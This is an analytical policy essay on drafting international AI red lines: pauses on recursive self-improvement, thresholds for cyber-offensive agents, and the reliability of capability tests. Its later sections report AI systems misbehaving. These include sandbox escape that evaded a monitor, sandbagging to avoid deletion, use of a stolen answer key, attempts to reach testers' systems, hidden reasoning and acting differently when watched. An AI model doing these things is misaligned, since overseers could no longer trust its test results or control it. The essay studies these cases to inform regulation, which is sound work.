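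"Explicit authorization" is the most important of the three terms and the easiest to satisfy with a formality. If one signature at the start of a project is enough, an executive could approve the development of the next five generations of a model and leave the agents to do the work. Every step would be authorized, but no human would understand what the agents were building. If a person must approve each change to the code, engineers would have to approve far more changes than they could read, like the officer who approves a weapon's target every few seconds.

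Requiring approval for each large training run would be more practical, because these runs are expensive and have a definite start. A treaty could require a named person to approve each run in advance, with a description of the model and the computing power involved, and could forbid approval of a successor until the previous model exists. Companies could comply today. These rules would prevent a single approval from covering a chain of models that each build the next, though they would not guarantee that the person understood the plans.

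The IDAIS requirement of human assistance goes further, because it rules out fully automated development even when someone approves it. But it needs to set a minimum amount of assistance, because a person who only presses the start button has arguably assisted, and so has a person who designed the whole experiment. Any minimum would probably look arbitrary, as The Future Society's experts in London predicted for limits on self-improvement in general.

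### A waiting period

On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive outlined legislation for leading AI developers that includes "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" (Amodei, 2026). Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the use of AI models to improve the next generation of models. Amodei notes that it ranges from models writing routine code for filtering data to a model building its successor, which builds another, without any human intervention or understanding. Amodei calls the latter "full RSI", says AI can't do it yet, and thinks it would be dangerous for any company to try.

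To draw a line between these extremes, Amodei suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a developer could not use a leading model "with significantly greater capabilities" to make future models more capable. A government agency could extend the period substantially. Anthropic has promised to try a shorter version voluntarily. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at improving later ones.

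This is mostly a conduct rule, since compliance depends on whether anyone at the company used the model during the 60-day wait. Nobody has to measure how far the AI is improving itself or how much of the work it did. But the rule still has a capability threshold, because the word "significantly" now determines which models have to wait.

Suppose regulators require a waiting period for any model that is significantly better than its predecessor, and define that as a gain of at least 10 points on an agreed test. If a company trains a model every month that scores 6 points more than the last one, none has to wait, yet the score rises by 72 points in a year. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that completed a waiting period or, if none has, with the best model in use when the rule began. The second new model would then be 12 points ahead and would have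 to wait. Regulators could instead make every new model wait, which would be clearer but would delay minor updates.

The start of the period also needs defining. Developers often keep training a model after they have a usable version, so a company could start the period with an early version and then use a later, stronger one. A treaty could start the period when the developer registers the exact file of weights, and treat any changed file as a new model.

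At least in Anthropic's version, the ban on using the model during the wait depends on the purpose of the work, with safety research still allowed. But a team might use the new model to write tests of dangerous behaviour, and a colleague might later use the same tests to train a better model. A rule that let developers only test a new model would leave much less room for argument, but it would delay safety research that might need the strongest model available.

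Critics mostly object that the wait is too short. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports the idea but estimates that it would not slow things down much. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the development of AI. Its model assumes that a 60-to-90-day wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every improvement, however small. The project's median estimates are:

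| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These estimates are very uncertain, as Lifland says, because they come from a model of events that have not happened. They still show why it matters what the rule restricts. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic also delayed a training run. Lifland says the delay was six weeks and calculates that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though the true figure may be slightly higher. Research continued during the delay. By this estimate, keeping the newest model out of the research department for two weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities more than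 delaying a training run for six weeks, provided the company withheld each new model in the same way.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day promise inadequate almost beyond words. He considers a case in which rapid self-improvement takes six more generations of Claude. Six consecutive waits of 14 days would total 84 days, while six of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. Lifland thinks many years are necessary and therefore wants an agreement with China, which a rule in American law would not provide.

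Some doubt whether the companies would slow down at all. When Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated pause in June 2026, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that it did not seem "a genuine call to slow down". Anthropic accepted at the time that the leading laboratories would need a credible way to show that they had slowed. A waiting period would be hard for outsiders to check because the forbidden use takes place inside the company.

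Drafters can change the length of the waiting period, but however long it is, the model may build its successor with no human involved once it ends. That is the "full RSI" that the rule is supposed to prevent. Waiting slows this process and gives people time to find problems, but Amodei's waiting rule does not itself require them to look for problems or to stop if they find any. Amodei puts risk assessments and the power to block a model in separate parts of the proposed legislation. A treaty that adopted only the waiting period would limit the pace of self-improvement without prohibiting any form of it. To make it a red line, drafters would have to add a rule, such as requiring a named person to approve each training run.

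## Release of cyber-offensive AI agents

OpenAI wrote down a capability threshold for cybersecurity, declared in September 2026 that one of its models had reached it, and then released the model. Drafters of a red line on cyber-offensive agents can therefore look at how a written threshold worked in practice.

### The Global Call's three examples

The Global Call for AI Red Lines would prohibit "the uncontrolled release of cyberoffensive agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure". Under the 2026 FAQ, this includes at minimum:

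- mass social-engineering attacks, assisted by AI and within reach of novices, that aim to collect login details at scale
- autonomous attacks on "hardened critical infrastructure targets" that cover the full kill chain, meaning every stage from studying the target to doing the damage
- the discovery and exploitation of zero-days (flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about) in a way that "systematically outpaces defensive patching cycles"

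The prohibition is on releasing agents, but the list consists of attacks, so presumably it covers any agent that can carry out one of them. The first example would then cover far too much, because it includes social engineering, and any chatbot that writes a convincing email can help a novice trick people into giving up their passwords. The example also fits the main sentence badly, since stealing 10,000 shoppers' passwords does not disrupt any infrastructure.

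"Uncontrolled release" clearly covers publishing a model's weights, which gives up control of them, and clearly excludes limiting access to vetted security staff and monitoring their work. A public chatbot with filters is harder to classify because the wording does not specify how good the filters must be. The wording also does not cover an agent that escapes by itself. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's test agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A rule about release would not cover such incidents unless drafters added a duty to contain agents under test.

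The phrase about patching refers to flaws and patches, which people can count, but the pace of discovery depends on how many copies of an agent somebody runs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one copy finds two exploitable flaws a day and the software's maintainers fix 30. Fifteen copies would match the maintainers and sixteen would outpace them, although the model is the same. The defenders' pace changes too. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as saying that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand flaws in October 2026 alone. AI is helping to find and fix those flaws, so an agent could fall below the line because defenders had acquired a similar one.

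Attackers may not need zero-days. In late November, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but added that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The third example would not cover an agent that only exploited old flaws quickly and cheaply.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

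OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on dangerous capabilities, sets more specific thresholds, with two levels for cybersecurity. A model reaches the High level if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, either by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until it has sufficiently minimised the risks.

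A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions, which the company restated in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026):

- It can find zero-days of all severity levels and develop working exploits for them "in many hardened real-world critical systems", without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new end-to-end attack strategies against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

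At this level OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards during development as well, even if it never plans to release the model.

Unlike the Global Call, these definitions specify how much human help the model may have and what it has to achieve, but they contain no numbers. "Many" could mean five systems or fifty, and on one route to each level, the descriptions of the target for High and Critical differ only by the word "reasonably". A similar word nearly kept delegates in Vienna from agreeing on blinding lasers.

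### Three tests of a "hardened" target

In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI announced that its model Astra met the Critical threshold on 1 September 2026. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop exploits for known flaws. Because Astra's training data might have included those flaws, OpenAI built a second version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra scored 39% on that version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. When experts tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, it found unknown flaws in both and built working exploits from them. Whether Astra met the first condition was open to dispute, because one browser and one operating system are arguably not "many" systems.

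Irregular, an outside testing firm, used the word "hardened" more cautiously. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concluded that using the model offensively could pose meaningful risk to real systems, but that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Irregular and OpenAI may both be right, since a target can be hardened without being fully hardened. Under a treaty, though, a developer could cite Irregular's finding to argue that its model had not crossed the red line.

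The strongest evidence came on 1 December from the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is the British institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated network that a model has to break into. The network represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. The institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. The designers had planted a weak route in earlier ranges but not in this one.

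| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both successful models received only a goal. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. The institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating. The results bear most directly on the second condition.

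A test like this measures the dangerous act much more directly than any laboratory trial of biological uplift. The network is simulated, but breaking into it takes the same skills as breaking into a real one, whereas Hong and colleagues had to use a safe substitute task. The test is also easy to repeat. Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78% under the same conditions (0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78).

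However, the result depends heavily on the test conditions. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not describe what a member of the public could do with the released version. Automated security software was running, but no security team was watching or responding. A setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the designers intended, although the models still had no login credentials. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds that the institute had turned off a Windows security feature that worked badly in the simulation, and that the systems lacked patches from September 2026 onwards.

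The lack of internet access may also have made the task harder for the models. The institute did not measure how much a skilled human attacker could achieve with a model's help, and it calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol might also have succeeded with more time, a larger computing budget or different prompts. The network's small size could have made the task harder or easier, since it gave an attacker fewer ways in but less to search.

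The absence of defenders probably matters most. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks and 52% on avoiding detection, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% and 51%. The newer model was barely better at staying hidden, and Zero Energy had no security team to detect it. A range with an alert security team might have given a different result, and so might one without the setup error. In the next version, the institute plans to test attacks from outside the network separately from attacks that start with a foothold inside it. A treaty that used the word "hardened" would have to specify the starting point, the defenders, the patches and the budget.

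Negotiators could do that by adopting a reference network, much as the laser protocol adopted the Snellen scale. The parties would then know exactly what a model had to break into. But the network probably wouldn't remain difficult for long. Zero Energy took five months to build, and its designers expected it to remain difficult for some time, but models solved it the first time the institute used it. It also represents a research company, so success there does not establish that a model could attack a power grid or a water system, as the Global Call's second example requires.

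### What followed the rating

The FAQ quotes a commitment in OpenAI's framework as evidence that companies already put red lines on behaviour into practice. For models at the Critical cyber level, the company said it would "halt further development" until it had "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a critical standard".

The order of events in 2026 makes it hard to tell whether this clause ever took effect. In February OpenAI deployed the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It tightened security and paused Astra activities that did not yet meet the new requirements. It also stopped certain frontier training for two weeks, but in response to the Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra. Smaller-scale work then continued under stricter controls, and on 28 August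 the company restarted a large training run it had held back. On 1 September it declared both that Astra was Critical and that the safeguards were good enough for release.

The quoted sentence leaves unclear which event starts the halt. If it starts when OpenAI confirms the rating, the company kept its commitment, because it had specified the safeguards by then. If it started on 7 August, when OpenAI could no longer rule the rating out, smaller-scale work should have waited for the new standards. Under either reading, specifying standards is enough to end a halt, and OpenAI itself decides whether a model is Critical and whether the standards suffice.

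Before release, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests and added monitoring that can stop unauthorised activity. It initially gave only a small group of testers access for advanced cybersecurity work, and a programme called Daybreak Blue was to extend that access to more defenders. In November the company released GPT-6.2 Astra and a second model, GPT-6.2 Sol, and rated both Critical. Thesis9 reports that a version of GPT-6.2 with fewer refusals is available only to approved security users, with monitoring.

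The highest level in OpenAI's framework sets a condition for release rather than an absolute prohibition. This may well be sensible, but it only weakly supports the claim that companies have begun to use red lines.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also preparing another version of the framework in August 2026. AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* describes how the 2025 version allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A treaty would remove part of the reason for that exception by binding the rivals too.

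Treaty drafters would have to decide in advance what happens when a model crosses the threshold, because models may soon reach it. The AI Security Institute estimates how long a cybersecurity task, measured by the time a human expert needs, a model can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and later models exceeded even that trend. If negotiators set a limit at tasks four times as long as today's best models can manage, a model would reach it in 16 months by the first estimate and in about nine by the second. By comparison, the talks on autonomous weapons have lasted nine years. If a treaty defined the threshold but left the response to a later meeting, developers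 might release several models above the threshold before the meeting took place.

### A ban on unsafeguarded release

Prohibiting the capability itself, the obvious alternative to OpenAI's approach, would deprive defenders of a tool they need. During OpenAI's tests, Astra discovered two zero-days, which the company is now reporting to the software's maintainers. An attacker would also have begun by finding the flaws. *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes how the British government is exploring the use of frontier models to protect its own systems, and a ban would take those models away. It would probably also cover the best programming assistants, since a model that understands code well enough to repair it can often find ways to break it.

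A ban on release without safeguards would let defenders keep the tools. It would be a conduct rule, like the one for models that might help make biological weapons. A capability threshold would still determine which models need safeguards, but mistakes would have milder consequences. If testers wrongly placed a harmless model above the line, its developer would have to add filters and vet some customers, but could still sell it.

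Defenders may gain less than this suggests. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, warned in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. This is a reason not to rely on wide release to protect everyone, but it is a weaker objection to restricted release, which at least gives defenders a head start.

However, "without safeguards" needs a definition, because a developer could otherwise add one feeble filter and claim to have complied. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get round its restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A persistent attacker can still try again, and no proposed red line states what refusal rate would be adequate. The rate also leaves out the separate classifiers that check for abuse. Drafters could instead require particular measures, such as checking the identity of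 customers who want advanced cyber functions, keeping records and cutting off abusers. Investigators could establish whether a developer had taken those steps, even if the steps did not stop every attack.

The most serious objection to banning unsafeguarded release concerns models with downloadable weights. Users can remove the safeguards from these models, so the ban would amount to a ban on publishing any such model above the capability threshold. The capability test would then matter as much as it would under an outright ban, and a disputed result could stop a developer from publishing at all. Exempting these models would be worse, because attackers would use them. The NCSC already attributes the lower cost of attacks largely to hacking frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Resellers can also give attackers access to closed models, but the developers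 of those models can close the accounts involved.

Time is also short for this red line. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* summarises tests in which the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the same gap applied to Astra, anyone could download a comparable model in the first half of 2027. However, the institute cautions that its finding does not predict whether open-weight models will match the most recent jumps in capability.

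The institute regards the gap as time for defenders to prepare, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. A treaty could protect that time by forbidding publication of the weights of any model above the threshold until a fixed number of months after defenders gained access to an equally capable one. The period would be easy to define, though "equally capable" would again depend on a test. But once the period ended, the model could lawfully be published, and nobody could withdraw it afterward. Governments that consider such agents always unacceptable would have to prohibit publication permanently, which would give developers of open-weight models good reason to contest the details of the test.

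## What capability tests can and cannot settle

The red lines on weapons of mass destruction, self-replication and cyber-offensive agents all depend partly on tests of what a model can do. Developers already use such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs. The stakes would be higher under a treaty, because a test result could stop a company from releasing a product, and the company's government would have good reason to challenge the result.

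### What a legal threshold asks of a test

Drink-driving law relies on an imperfect measurement and works fairly well. In England and Wales, drivers commit an offence if they have more than 35 micrograms of alcohol in 100 millilitres of breath. The limit is only a proxy, since the real concern is whether someone can drive safely, and people differ in how well they tolerate alcohol. But it has four features that an AI threshold would also need:

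- a fixed quantity that both sides in a dispute understand in the same way
- repeatable results, so that a second approved device, or a second laboratory, would reach the same verdict
- known error rates
- a rule for doubtful results

To allow for doubtful results, British police take two samples from a driver and use the lower reading, and they do not normally charge anyone whose reading is below 40.

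None of the tests behind the three AI red lines has all four features yet.

### Low scores and elicitation

The quantity is hard to fix because a model's score depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting its best performance. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured part of this effect at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They gave leading models far more tokens than benchmarks usually allow and let them submit answers repeatedly.

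| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
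| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. The results on hacking puzzles matter more for red lines. All ten models that attempted these puzzles were still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens, so nobody knows how well they would have done with more. The researchers also used deliberately simple methods and describe their results as a lower bound. Newer models made better use of large token budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget would increasingly understate what newer models can do.

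Test results also depend on elicitation, which includes the tools and prompts given to the model. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which better elicitation on certain tasks changed the results much more than a newer model did. A regulator who used better tools to test this year's model than to test last year's could easily mistake the effect of the tools for an improvement in the model.

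McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a model's ability as a curve that rises with the budget. This is good scientific practice, but a treaty would still have to specify a budget. If it set the budget at 50 million tokens, laboratories could compare their results, but attackers could use more. If it set the budget at $10,000, the test would reflect what attackers can afford, but the money would buy more tokens as prices fell, so an unchanged model could be under the line in January and over it in December.

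Benchmarks can also overstate ability because, as *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out, test tasks may closely resemble the tasks on which developers trained the model. The paper distinguishes a model's average performance from the best it can do with enough resources. For a dangerous ability, the relevant measure is the best performance, since an attacker needs to succeed only once. To measure it, testers can help the model past incidental obstacles, such as a CAPTCHA, but they can't do this by hand across hundreds of tasks. A few long, closely supervised attempts may therefore reveal more about a dangerous ability than a large benchmark, although they give a much less precise success rate.

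### Which system the result describes

AISI tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview under the same name. McFadyen and colleagues note that the newer version was the first model to complete both of the cyber ranges the institute then had. A result for the older version would therefore have been out of date even though the model's name had not changed.

Further training can change a test's result even more. Researchers have built "password-locked" models, which imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contains a password. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) reports that training such a model on a few good examples often recovers the hidden ability. Users who can download a model's weights can also retrain it, so a test of the original version doesn't show what they will be able to do with it.

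The result also depends on the model's tools and safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards off and live internet access, which was standard at the time. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that after agents in such tests acted against real people and organisations, the institute paused the riskiest tests and tightened internet access before it resumed most of its work. It had allowed internet access because real attackers have it. A safer test may therefore measure a slightly less capable system, and results from before and after the change are not strictly comparable.

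Another AISI experiment measured whether models could break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what they can reach, without alerting a monitor that saw only their actions. The Chinese news site ifeng reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded in 45% of its attempts in the weakest sandbox, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. If refusals count as failures, the success rate is about 16%. Both figures are for a pre-release version without safeguards.

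Drafters could settle most of these questions in the text. They could require a test of the exact model weights, with safeguards off and with the tools an attacker would have, and another test after retraining if users will be able to retrain the model. Each combination would then need its own set of test runs.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose a treaty prohibits releasing any model that completes a certain dangerous task in at least 1% of attempts, a limit invented for this example. The developer has to show with 95% confidence that its model's success rate is below 1%.

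The developer runs the model 50 times, and it never succeeds. But a model at the forbidden level, with a true success rate of exactly 1%, would have a 0.99⁵⁰ chance, or about 61%, of failing all 50 attempts and so passing the test.

To find out what 50 failures do rule out, the developer calculates the success rate *p* at which 50 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)⁵⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 5.8%

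The true rate could therefore be as high as 5.8%. To get the limit below 1%, the developer needs enough runs, *n*, that a model at 1% would fail all of them no more than 5% of the time:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

That means 299 runs without a single success.

| Runs, all failures | Highest success rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
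| 299 | Just under 1% |
| 2,995 | Just under 0.1% |

McFadyen and colleagues ran each task five times under each set of conditions. Five runs per task are reasonable for estimating an average over many tasks, but five failures on a single dangerous task would show almost nothing about whether a model can do it.

The treaty also needs a rule for what happens if the model succeeds once. A single success in 299 runs means the test no longer shows that the rate is below 1%, though it doesn't prove that the rate is above 1%. A developer that planned from the start to allow one success would need 473 runs. The number of runs must be fixed in advance, because a developer that could keep adding runs until the model passed would have a better chance of passing than the 95% standard implies. A strict test will also fail some safe models. A model with a true rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, has about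 a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in 299 runs.

This is affordable for tests that run on computers. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra on the British cyber range was $168 a run, and at that rate 299 runs would cost about $50,000. It is much harder for uplift trials, where each result takes a person weeks in a laboratory.

A 1% limit may also be too high. An attacker who makes 299 attempts with a model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 95% chance of at least one success. That risk may be acceptable if each attempt is slow and easy to detect, but not if a program can make all of them overnight.

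### Tests that stop telling models apart

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 benchmarks and counted one as saturated when the leading models' scores were too close to separate statistically. By their index, 29 of the 60 were highly saturated, including 43% of those less than two years old. Keeping the questions private made no clear difference, though only four benchmarks did so. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, because they measure small differences more precisely.

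Tests of dangerous abilities have the same problem as these general benchmarks. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the institute has been building progressively harder cyber tests since 2023. Models have since solved even the institute's hardest cyber range.

A saturated test can't rank the leading models, but it can still correctly show that they are all over a fixed threshold. The test is inadequate when the threshold compares each new model with the best existing one, or when a treaty also sets a higher level that the test can't measure.

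Regulators also need to be able to replace a test without moving the red line. If the limit was 60% on the old test, they have to work out which score on the new one represents the same level of capability. They could do this by running the same models on both tests, much as examination boards compare papers from different years. They would have to do it before the old test is saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish between them.

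### Joint testing and standards

Most of the problems so far are ordinary measurement problems, and governments have started to work on them together. In 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, according to AISI. In May 2026 AISI agreed to collaborate with its Australian counterpart on best practices in evaluation. AISI published dozens of evaluations in 2024, and in June 2026 it released more of the software behind its tests, so that a second laboratory can run the same test and check whether it gets the same result.

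A joint test, however, doesn't show that a result is repeatable. To show that, laboratories would have to test the same model separately and compare their verdicts, ideally without seeing each other's results first. McFadyen and colleagues warn that their scores are not directly comparable with published ones, because they used a subset of the tasks and larger budgets. Two laboratories could therefore score the same model differently without either making a mistake.

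Formal technical standards are further off, so treaty drafters cannot yet simply refer to one, though a treaty could create demand for them. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) describes an effort to develop practices with the industry that "could later inform formal technical standards". AISI says it does not want to impose requirements on developers.

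*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) is the closest thing to an international consensus on testing. More than 100 experts contributed, and 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union nominated members of its advisory panel. According to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, the report warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. This leaves room for tests as one kind of evidence among several. But the report also found that reliable testing before release "has become harder to conduct" (quoted in Briefly's *Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems*), partly because models more often distinguish tests from real use.

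### Models that recognise a test

This kind of recognition is known as evaluation awareness. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. Models don't seem to treat everything as a test, though. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which Anthropic examined its models' internal states and found signs of recognition in about 26% of the problems in one coding benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations.

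The 96% figure does not show that Mythos 5.2's suspicion changed its behaviour, and the evidence on how awareness affects behaviour is mixed. The figure also comes from a test of what the model chooses to do, whereas a capability threshold concerns what it can do.

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of being tested, and less when researchers added it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment that it calls very tentative. When a line added to the prompt said that the task was part of a benchmark, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's hardly changed.

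OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. Their paper, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference to its score, but telling it what the test measured moved the score substantially, in one direction if the description was correct and in the other if it was wrong.

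If models always behaved better in tests than in real use by about the same amount, regulators could correct for the difference. They can't if models behave better in some tests and worse in others. The difference may also be unknown. Anthropic's system card linked test awareness to a specific choice in 43% of the transcripts in one audit of Mythos 5.2. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of whether awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much.

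Vishwarupe and colleagues define the gap as the rate of a behaviour in tests minus its rate in real use. In their example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, the limit is 10%, and other evidence suggests a gap of −20 percentage points. The real rate is then 5% − (−20%) = 25%, well over the limit. More test runs would make the 5% more precise but would not reveal the gap. Likewise, the 299 clean runs in the earlier example cannot show what a model can do if it holds back whenever it recognises the task.

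Sandbagging is deliberately underperforming on a capability test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then deliberately failed the test to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. A legal threshold could make sandbagging more likely, because its text would be public and future models would probably train on a document that states which score leads to a ban.

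A success on a capability test is much better evidence than a failure, because a model can hide an ability it has but usually can't fake one it lacks. The main exception is cheating. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe how Claude Opus 4.6 guessed which benchmark it was taking, found the answer key and used it. AISI reports that in one of its cyber tests, which a setup error had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems. A treaty could therefore let a success trigger its safeguards after testers have checked the record for cheating, and accept a failure only with some evidence that the model was really trying.

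Testers have some ways to get that evidence. *What Lies Beyond Perception* describes experiments that added random noise to a model's weights. This normally makes a model worse, but in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark, it raised the scores of models that were concealing an ability. Retraining can have a similar effect. Both methods require access to the weights, which outside testers often lack. Apollo Research (2026), a firm that tests models for deception, argues that outside testers need deeper access of this kind.

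Another method is to read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, but this is becoming less reliable. In AISI's tests, Opus 4.6 recognised evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. Models can also do more reasoning without writing it down. According to ifeng, GPT-6 Astra worked without written steps on mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, and solved them. The previous best was about six minutes. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected.

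Regulators have already dealt with a product that could detect when it was being tested. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to run more cleanly during laboratory emissions tests. On the road, some of them emitted up to 40 times the nitrogen oxides that American rules allowed. The European Union later added tests on ordinary roads, with an allowance for the lower accuracy of portable instruments. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison with real work is similar, and OpenAI has begun to track the gap.

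Real-world testing works less well for the abilities that the three red lines cover. An inspector can drive a car on a public road, but can't release a model to see whether it helps someone make a weapon. Volkswagen's engineers also wrote the code that made its cars behave differently in tests, so investigators could find it in the software. A model can learn to do this without anyone intending it, and there may be no such code to find.

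## Replacing capability thresholds with rules that are easier to define

A treaty can avoid some of these testing problems if its rules do not depend on what a model can do. It could limit something that is easier to measure, specify what developers must do before a release, let an expert body set the figures, or ban the harm itself or the intent to cause it.

### A limit on computing power

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would wipe out humanity if anyone built it with anything like today's methods. The book's website has *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which would stop anyone from building such an AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains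 a closely related text with longer notes.

Both drafts define superintelligence as an AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test for that, so the article on training instead caps computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
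| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report before starting; the international authority can monitor or pause the run |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

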